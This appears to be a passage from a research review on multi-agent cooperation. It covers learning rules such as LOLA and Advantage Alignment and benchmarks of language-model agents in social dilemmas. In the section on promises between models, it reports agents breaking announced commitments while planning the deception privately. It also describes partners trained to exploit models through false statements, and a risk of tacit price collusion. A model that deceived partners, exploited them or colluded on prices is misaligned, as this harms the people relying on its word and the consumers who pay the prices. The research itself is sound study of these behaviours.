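An untrained model played tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma when prompted to, but detailed instructions for the two splitting games did not produce robust cooperation.

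### Which parts of the training matter

Piche and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained three runs of each version. The table shows how much agents earned when paired with copies of themselves.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison within groups | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
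| No Advantage Alignment term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was needed in all three games. Without it, the agents became greedy even though they still trained against current and earlier copies of themselves, so self-play alone doesn't explain their cooperation. Training against earlier copies mattered most in Split No-Comm, where agents became greedy without it. The comparison within groups was essential in Trust-and-Split, where random hands and free conversation make rewards especially noisy. It couldn't make a difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where only the players' moves are random.

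For each game, the researchers chose the smallest β that reliably kept agents from becoming greedy, and these values ranged from 0.5 to 2. Too large a β creates a perverse incentive because the extra term is a product, so it is also positive when the agent's own past advantages and its partner's present advantage are both negative. Agents with a high β learned to increase this term by doing badly themselves.

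Training was also fragile. In the failed runs, the probabilities computed by the training program gradually diverged from those the model had used to generate its text. The updates became less accurate, and the model's language deteriorated until it often failed to follow the required format. When the researchers reused the Trust-and-Split settings unchanged on Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. The evidence that Advantage Alignment can make language models reciprocate therefore comes only from the Qwen-2.5 family, whereas the drift towards greedy play appeared in every family tested.

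Once trained, an Advantage Alignment agent needs no special information about its partner, but calculating A₂ during training requires both players' rewards. These are easy to get when one developer trains an agent against copies of itself. Two companies whose agents learn from dealing with each other would have to share their rewards or estimate each other's, and each might gain by misreporting its own.

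## The choice of learning rule as a game of its own

A company that could gain by misreporting its agent's rewards might also gain by changing how the agent learns. LOLA and Advantage Alignment lead to cooperation when both agents use them, but a developer need not use the same method as its rivals. Choosing a learning rule is therefore a game in which each developer's payoff is what its agent earns. Self-interested developers will all keep using a rule only if none of them could earn more by switching while the others keep it.

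### LOLA against other rules

Foerster and colleagues worked out part of this game for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using exact gradients. They paired naive learners and LOLA agents with each other and with second-order LOLA agents, which assume that their partner uses LOLA. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the row agent's payoff first.

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner | Second-order LOLA partner |
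|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning against every partner in the table. Switching from naive learning to LOLA also helps the partner, since a naive learner gets −1.54 with a LOLA partner and only −1.99 with another naive learner. If two developers could choose only between these rules, both would pick LOLA out of self-interest and end up with the best result for both.

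Second-order LOLA correctly models a LOLA partner, yet it earns −1.17 against one, while LOLA earns −1.04 against the same kind of partner. Two developers who use LOLA are therefore in equilibrium if these three rules are the only ones available. Foerster and colleagues did not pair two second-order agents, but that pair would also be an equilibrium if each agent averaged at least −1.14.

The equilibrium disappears when there are more rules to choose from. Foerster and colleagues expected that a global search might find ways to exploit LOLA, and M-FOS did exploit it when trained by such a search. So a developer whose rival is committed to LOLA would gain by switching to M-FOS.

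LOLA's advantage also depends on the game. In a tournament against several older algorithms, including Q-learning, it had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) paired LOLA with SOS in the tandem game. Two SOS agents again did better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS partner. Developers choosing between the two rules therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and without an agreement both would choose LOLA.

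### Efficient learning equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, set a much stricter standard. A learning algorithm tells a player what to do after every possible history, so it is a strategy for the repeated game. They can therefore require two algorithms to be best replies to each other among all possible strategies. Since the players don't know the payoffs at first, this must hold in every game they might be playing.

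An efficient learning equilibrium must also work quickly. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there must be a number of rounds T, growing only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of actions k, after which two conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- If both players follow their algorithms, each averages at least its payoff in some Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, minus ε.
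- If one player abandons its algorithm, its average payoff rises by at most ε.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such an equilibrium exists if the players can see each other's actions and payoffs. In their algorithm, the players first try all k² combinations of actions. They then compute a Nash equilibrium of the game and play it from then on, using an agreed order to choose one if there are several. If one player departs from the exploration schedule, the other holds it to its minimax value.

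The punisher may not yet know the payoffs it needs to choose a punishment. It therefore assumes that every untried combination of actions gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff, and plays the punishment that would be best if this were true. Either the punishment works, or the deviator does better than expected and the punisher learns the true payoff for that combination. This can happen only once per combination, so the deviator soon has no way left to escape punishment.

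In the prisoner's dilemma, the players would explore for four rounds and then defect forever, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Learning rules can therefore be in equilibrium and still produce the worst joint outcome. In a variant, Pareto-ELE, the players aim for the highest total payoff, which here comes from mutual cooperation. Pareto-ELE also exists when players see each other's actions and payoffs.

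Without a view of the other's payoffs, the guarantee fails. Brafman and Tennenholtz show this with two games that look identical to Player 1:

| Player 1, Player 2 | Player 1's payoff in both games | Player 2's payoff in game A | Player 2's payoff in game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Bottom, Left | 5 | −100 | 11 |
| Bottom, Right | 1 | 500 | 10 |

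The only equilibrium of game A is (Bottom, Right), and that of game B is (Top, Left). The algorithms must reach the equilibrium of whichever game they are playing. But in game B, Player 2 can behave exactly as it would in game A. Player 1 can't tell the difference and moves to Bottom, which raises Player 2's payoff from 9 to 10 and cuts Player 1's from 6 to 1.

When the players always receive the same reward, they have no reason to hide anything from each other, and a very simple rule is enough. Both choose actions at random for long enough to try every combination, and then each repeats the action it took when the reward was highest. In the climbing game, this rule would get them the reward of 11 that gradient learners miss.

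Tennenholtz (2012), in *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, also requires the algorithms to recover if players fail to follow them for a while. Even then, the equilibrium protects a developer only if its rival has adopted the matching algorithm. If a naive learner strayed from the exploration schedule, Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm would treat it as a deviator and punish it.

### Misreporting goals to one's own agent

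A user who can't choose the learning rule may still choose what the agent tries to achieve. Advertisers, for instance, often tell an automated bidding agent what a click is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, find that when all users' agents minimize regret, users can often gain by giving their own agents false information.

In one of their examples, two firms each decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and both firms have a cost of 1/2 per unit. The firms report their costs to their agents, and the agents' average play approaches the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs.

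| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

An agent that believes its costs are low produces more, and the rival's agent responds by producing less. A regret-minimizing agent never takes this response into account, but the firm using it can, by understating its costs to the agent. A firm that misreports alone earns exactly its Stackelberg value. When both firms misreport, each one's best response to the other is to claim costs of 2/5, and both earn less than if they had told the truth.

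In another example, misreporting benefits both users, raising one user's payoff from 2 to nearly 3. In a variant of matching pennies, each user gains by lying if the other is truthful, but in equilibrium both lie and earn what they would have earned if both had been truthful. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, truthful reporting is an equilibrium, because a truthful rival's agent learns to defect however the other agent plays.

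### Learners that can see each other's policies

A commitment or a threat works better if the other side can see it. In Hutter's experiments, two agents play a single-round prisoner's dilemma, update their policies and play again, with no memory of earlier rounds. Each agent scores 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 40 and the other scores 0. Before moving, an agent can simulate how its partner will play against it. The partner may also be simulating the agent, so to keep the simulations from going on forever, each must, at least 0.1% of the time, decide without simulating.

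Each policy consists of four probabilities: simulating the partner, cooperating without a simulation, cooperating after a simulated cooperation, and cooperating after a simulated defection. The counterpart of a tit-for-tat player is an agent that nearly always simulates its partner and copies the simulated move, and that cooperates when it does not simulate. Caspar Oesterheld had proposed this policy earlier, and Hutter asked whether agents could learn something like it.

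Naive learners always ended in mutual defection. LOLA agents almost always cooperated when their look-ahead rate was about three times their actual step size, but they cooperated less reliably at much higher rates.

Hutter also started both agents close to Oesterheld's policy, so they cooperated from the start. LOLA pairs kept cooperating for all 1,000 updates, but cooperation between naive learners began to decline after a few hundred. Against a partner that copies but sometimes errs, an agent does better by cooperating without simulating, because copying a simulated defection provokes retaliation. Naive learners therefore simulate less and less, until their partners have no reason to cooperate. LOLA's shaping term counteracts this drift.

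Hutter then treated the look-ahead rate as the developers' choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rate of 3 was close to the best reply to every rate tested, and two LOLA agents that used it averaged 29.79 out of a possible 30, so selfish developers would do well. In Chicken, where a crash gives each agent −30, 3 was again the best choice or close to it, but two such agents averaged only 21.17. Naive pairs average 20, with one agent always swerving and the other always driving straight. When a LOLA agent with a rate of 3 played one with a rate of 1, the first averaged 33 and the second 9.8. Transparency helped the agents cooperate but did little to settle which should give way.

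### Agents that predict themselves

Two copies of the same program may have a reason to cooperate even if neither can inspect the other. Nash equilibrium leaves this reason out because it holds the partner's policy fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to Nash equilibrium for agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict.

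Such an agent has beliefs about whole worlds, each of which includes both its own policy and its partner's. Its move is then evidence about which world it is in, and therefore about what its partner is doing at the same moment, although neither move causes the other. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, including beliefs about what its move would reveal about the others. These beliefs must also agree with what happens in play.

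Suppose each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma believes that the other will cooperate if and only if it cooperates itself. Each then expects a payoff of −1 from cooperating and −2 from defecting, so both cooperate, as each predicted the other would. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could get 0 by defecting while the other still cooperated.

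Meulemans and colleagues show how agents could arrive at such beliefs. In their example, two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the present round, so threats have no effect. Each agent starts out believing with probability α that its partner is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the partner's policy was drawn independently from the same range of policies.

If π is the agent's current probability that its partner is a copy, its own cooperation makes the partner's cooperation more likely by π. With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperating is worthwhile when 2π exceeds 1. The threshold is again c/b, but it now applies to the agent's belief in similarity instead of to reciprocity.

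With α = 0.3, both agents start by defecting. Every round in which their moves match raises π, since an independent partner would have been less likely to match. They switch permanently to cooperation once the policies that would have defected in every round so far have a combined initial probability below 3/7, or about 43%. If the policies that would defect forever have a combined initial probability of at least 3/7, the agents never cooperate. Both outcomes are approximate subjective embedded equilibria, so the agents' initial beliefs determine which one they reach. Meulemans and colleagues favour a high α because a world with two copies of one agent is simpler to describe than one with two different agents.

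They also prove that embedded agents in a repeated game come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent initially assigns some probability to the true world. This condition is hard to meet because the true world contains a partner whose policy depends on its own beliefs about the agent. They meet it by using a highly idealized predictor.

There is an old dispute about whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy of oneself. Causal decision theory recommends defection, because an agent's choice has no effect on its copy's choice and defecting gives it a higher reward whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

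Subjective embedded equilibrium also excludes very little, because agents never test their beliefs about moves they never make. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* proves that if its PPI agents settle where they predict play perfectly, the result is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. But the proof allows the agents to believe that any untried move would bring the worst possible reward forever. With such beliefs, any fixed sequence of moves would qualify, including the mutual defection these agents learned when they had no varied partners.

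### Equilibria of the game and outcomes of learning

The folk theorem describes what players could sustain, and the convergence theorems describe where certain learners settle. The two often differ:

| Outcome | Nash equilibrium of the game? | What learners do |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection, repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Most naive pairs end there |
| Mutual tit-for-tat, same game | Yes, if players are patient | Naive pairs rarely reach it, LOLA pairs often do |
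| Equal odds, matching pennies | Yes | Naive learners move away, LOLA agents approach it |
| Excess force in the tandem game | No, each rider would gain by easing off | LOLA agents settle there |
| High prices between Q-learners | Usually not, since most agents could earn more | Agents settle there after long training |
| M-FOS exploiting a naive learner | No, the learner would gain by always defecting | It continues while the learner keeps following its gradient |

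The outcomes that are not equilibria last because the learners don't find, or don't look for, changes that would benefit them. A developer can detect this with the best-reply search that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used on frozen pricing agents.

That test can miss outcomes that depend on continued learning. Two frozen agents with Oesterheld's policy would keep cooperating, and neither could gain by switching policies. But Hutter's naive learners, which started close to that policy, drifted away from it, while his LOLA agents kept cooperating. To find out whether cooperation would continue under a different learning rule, a developer has to change the rule and let both agents keep learning.

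## How language model agents treat one another when they were not trained together

Most language models in use don't keep learning from the partners they meet. Their developers train them on human text and on tasks that mostly involve no rival, then freeze the parameters. A defection that succeeds in one conversation doesn't change those parameters, so the models don't receive the gradient updates that drive naive learners into mutual defection.

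A language model agent that was not trained with its partner can still adapt to it in context, but it loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, unless someone saves that information. The partner can't shape the agent over many learning updates, as M-FOS does with naive learners, but may still shape its behaviour within a conversation. The agent's opening moves come chiefly from its prompt and from habits learned from its training data, rather than from play against this partner. Copies of one model share those habits, so if two copies cooperate, that may only show that each tends to cooperate whatever the other does.

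The prompt also sets each agent's goal. In most of the experiments below, the researchers tell each agent to maximize its own payoff, so those results describe agents with selfish instructions.

### Four ways to make cooperation worthwhile

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played in every possible combination, three times each, in four games:

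- **Prisoner's dilemma.** This is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff.
- **Public goods game.** Each of three players can contribute 1 point, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among all three.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the return.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gains 2 more and the other loses 2.

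In a single round, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game. Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning also defected, although earlier studies had associated defection with reasoning models. Naive learners would also end up defecting in these games, but this is little evidence of how the models came to defect, because an agent that knows the payoffs and is told to maximize its own can work out that it should defect without any practice.

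Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player met a new partner every round and saw that partner's record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players could let a mediator move for them according to a published plan. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on their moves. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

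The table gives average payoffs across the four games, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earned more became a larger share of the population.

| Rules | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
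| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not computed |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not computed |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Equilibrium analysis doesn't predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of rules can support full cooperation in equilibrium, and that permanent defection is also an equilibrium under each.

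The ranking makes more sense in light of how much an agent has to work out. Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma lets each player who cooperates collect 2 from the other. Against a cooperator, a player now gets 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating. Cooperation is better either way, so even a naive learner would come to cooperate. In this game, 81% of the models' proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. When the game is repeated instead, an agent has a reason to cooperate only if it considers how its partner will respond later.

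Contracts could also produce lopsided payoffs. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have received if everyone had cooperated fully. Both averages varied widely between repetitions, and the gap mostly closed after selection.

Repetition worked well in the trust game (0.89 on the same scale) and the prisoner's dilemma (0.77), but much less well in the traveler's dilemma (0.36) and the public goods game (0.33), where several models often defected in the first round. The prisoner's dilemma score is far higher than that of naive learners, whose payoffs in the repeated game end close to 0 on this scale. The models evidently already had some tendency to reciprocate that they had not learned from each other. Piche and colleagues trained language models against one another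 and found that selfish training can remove this tendency.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference. That fits the theory, since tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in this game whenever the chance is above 1/2. In the reputation setting where players saw only their partner's own record, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as further rounds became more likely, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable.

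The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated with someone else than with partners who had no record yet, which is hard to reconcile with any account of reciprocity. This result doesn't bear on McAvoy and colleagues' finding that changing partners helps naive learners, because the agents in that study played a whole repeated game with each partner before moving on.

Selection among these models is a version of the choice developers face between learning rules, and here it favoured cooperation. But it covered only six general-purpose models. A new agent trained to exploit the survivors might have done better than any of them, and Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to later work.

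### Longer memory, less cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, using seven open models and versions of the same four games. Two or three copies of one model played for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The agents were told to maximize their long-run payoff. The researchers ran each setting three times, both with and without written reasoning before each move.

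The table shows how often agents cooperated, in per cent, for a selection of the results:

| Model and game | Reasoning | 1 round visible | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | Yes | 99 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | No | 99 | 97 | 59 | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prisoner's dilemma | Yes or no | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | Yes | 100 | 51 | 33 | 7 |
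| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods game | Yes | 0 | 74 | 75 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods game | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "memory cursed", meaning that cooperation declines as the visible history grows. Some of these declines are small, such as Mistral-7B's in the trust game, from 38% cooperation with two visible rounds to 35% with 80. Others are large and occur in models of quite different sizes.

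The content of the history matters more than its length. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Their explanation is that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and a long history keeps all of it in the prompt. An agent that sees only two rounds loses the record of earlier defections and can start again.

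Forgetting thus has the same effect as generosity in tit-for-tat. It is less clear whether the agents are learning by the mechanisms described earlier. If each agent adapted in context as a naive learner, a longer history could move the pair further towards mutual defection. But a model that simply continues the pattern in its prompt would behave in much the same way, and replacing the records would help in both cases. Sandholm and Crites found that longer histories helped their Q-learners, which had far more rounds to learn how to use them.

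Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. With 80 visible rounds, it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game from 100% to 7%. Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with the game in which each model's cooperation fell most, which makes the effect look more uniform than it was. For example, in the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, Gemma never contributed without reasoning but contributed 53% of the time with it. Without reasoning, Gemma also contributed 79% of the time when exactly three rounds were visible, but never when two or five were. Several other models show similar jumps at three rounds, to levels close to their results with reasoning, so something may have gone wrong in that batch.

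Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma even when it saw no history and wrote no reasoning. Without the history, it could not have been responding to its partner's moves, so its 100% cooperation rate is not evidence of reciprocity. Two copies with this habit never defect against each other, so their record is the same whether or not they would retaliate against a defection.

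The same doubt applies to the remedy that Liu and colleagues tried. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final move, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to value the future or to cooperate regardless, and games between copies that nearly always cooperate can't distinguish the two.

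### Partners that exploit

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with partners that do test the difference, the extortionate and generous programs from Hilbe and colleagues' experiment with students. Each game lasted 30 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two of the models were ordinary instruction-following models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B), and the other three wrote out extended reasoning (Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Olmo-3-7B).

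Jung and colleagues measured how much more often a model cooperates with generous programs than with extortionate ones. Qwen scored +0.53, DeepSeek +0.33 and Olmo +0.02, while the two instruction-following models averaged −0.03. A second measure is how much more often a model cooperates after mutual cooperation than after its partner has betrayed it. Gemma scored +0.14 and Llama −0.28, which means Llama cooperated more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance.

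The second measure is close to the degree of reciprocity, and it indicates what a partner would learn. Suppose both players are cooperating and the partner defects once. It gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately, but in the next round it risks getting 0 instead of 3, so its expected loss is 3 times the model's drop in cooperation. Ignoring effects beyond that round, defecting leaves the partner worse off only if the drop exceeds 2/3. The partner would lose about 0.4 against Gemma and nothing against Llama. A naive learner would therefore learn to defect against either model, and tests of how much copies of the model cooperate with each other would not reveal this.

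Cooperating with these fixed extortioners benefits the model, so it is not in itself a mistake. But the two instruction-following models cooperated about equally with both kinds of program, which looks more like a general habit than a response to the incentives.

The reasoning models more often refused to cooperate with extortioners. Many students also refused, apparently because they wanted fairness, but the models seem to have done so for a different reason. In one trace, Qwen calculated that if its partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, so it defected. This calculation, unlike a wish for fairness, would also favour defecting against a generous partner.

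When Jung and colleagues added one sentence to Qwen's prompt, reminding it that maximizing the payoff of one round may not give the highest total, its score for telling the two kinds of program apart rose from +0.53 to +0.80. Its drop in cooperation after a betrayal was then 0.91, well above 2/3. The same reminder did not help the instruction-following model they tried. Theories of learning don't cover this effect, since no parameter changed. The effect also means that a measurement of reciprocity applies to a model together with its prompt.

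Jung and colleagues found more sensitivity to reputation than Tewolde and colleagues did. Their models played single rounds against strangers, each with a public score between −5 and 5. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high scorers than with low scorers, and instruction-following models 37 points more. A single score is easier to use than a list of past rounds, which may explain part of the difference, but the studies also used different models and payoffs.

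### Promises between different models

Agents that can talk have another way to influence each other. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced a move and then chose its actual move. Afterwards it rated how much it trusted each of the others and saw these ratings in the next round. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick.

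How often a model kept its word depended heavily on the game. In groups made up of copies of itself, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in one game and 15% in another. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 62%, and Llama's from 10% to 99%. In the games where agents broke their word most often, their private plans already contained the deception in more than 90% of cases. The model generates these plans as text, so they may not reflect how it reached its decision.

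Broken promises are a poor guide to who is harmed. The clearest case is the diner's dilemma, where five people split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each diner gets a payoff of 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. If only one diner orders the expensive meal, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. Each expensive order raises the payoff of the diner who places it by 3.8 and lowers every other diner's payoff by 1.2.

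| Group | Lone agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama agents | – | 2.99 |
| Five GPT agents | – | 2.00 |
| One Claude agent, four GPT agents | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One Llama agent, four GPT agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama agent, four Claude agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |

Agents in both the Llama and the GPT groups almost never ordered the meals they had announced. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, so their deception did no damage, while the GPT agents ordered expensive ones.

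In the last two rows, the lone Llama agent spoke first. All five agents' payoffs match what they would get if Llama ordered cheap meals in 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude, while the others always ordered expensive ones. Llama therefore cooperated less with these partners than with copies of itself, but still often enough to be exploited. In rounds when Llama ordered a cheap meal, each of the others got 3.2, more than the 3 that each agent gets when everyone orders cheap meals. But the others averaged less than 3 over the whole game, so all five would have done better if everyone had always ordered cheap meals.

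Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. Llama did even worse when it spoke last and had everyone else's announcements, which supports this explanation. But the explanation fits the all-Llama groups badly, because agents in those groups ordered cheap meals after the others announced expensive ones.

Naive learners would all end up ordering expensive meals, since that is better whatever the others do. GPT and Claude both did so from the start. Llama doesn't fit this prediction, because it kept losing through all ten rounds, and nobody had shaped it into cooperating either. It cooperated out of a habit that works with its own copies but led to losses in this group, much as Q-learners lose the benefit of their coordination when they meet partners from another training session.

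In groups of GPT and Claude agents, both models began by promising cheap meals and ordering expensive ones, but by the fourth round they announced their expensive orders truthfully. Their average trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, while everyone's payoff remained 2.00. A learner that followed only its payoff would have had no reason to become honest, because the announcements didn't change what anyone ordered. Trust ratings in this experiment tracked whether agents did what they said, not whether they cooperated.

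### Telling reciprocity from politeness

Cooperation is reciprocity if it survives a partner trained to exploit it. Politeness is cooperation out of habit, and it lasts only until a partner takes advantage. Piche and colleagues trained a partner to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, but none of the four studies did this with the models they tested.

The easiest way to tell the two apart is to force one agent to defect, as in the Q-learning experiments with forced price cuts. How far the other agent's cooperation drops shows whether the defection benefited the defector. How long cooperation takes to return shows whether the other agent forgives, which matters because Liu and colleagues' results suggest that some models don't forgive when they can see the whole record. The forced defection should come at different points in the game and in runs with different history lengths.

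As with the price cuts, a single deviation can mislead, so a partner trained against the frozen model and its prompt gives a stronger test. The table compares both payoffs with those of mutual cooperation:

| Trained partner's payoff | Model's payoff | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | About the same | The model reciprocates |
| Higher | Lower | The partner exploits the model |
| Lower | Higher | The model exploits its partner |
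| Lower | Lower | Cooperation has failed |

The partner should be able to talk wherever the deployed agents can. A partner limited to two moves could never make the kind of false statement that helped beat GPT-OSS-120B.

Two further comparisons would separate the model's own behaviour from the effects of its partners and its prompt. Pairing it with other companies' models removes the advantage of shared habits, which hid Llama's weakness in the diner's dilemma. Repeating the tests with differently worded prompts shows how much the result depends on a phrase such as Jung and colleagues' reminder. A developer would have to run both comparisons on the model it plans to deploy, because stronger models have already replaced those in these studies.

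Language models that set prices should be tested in the same way. Two copies of a model might keep prices high because each expects undercutting to start a price war, because training gave both a preference for round or familiar prices, or because their prompts stress long-term profit. The best-reply search that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used on Q-learners would show whether undercutting is profitable. If it is, a competitor using a different model could bring prices down.
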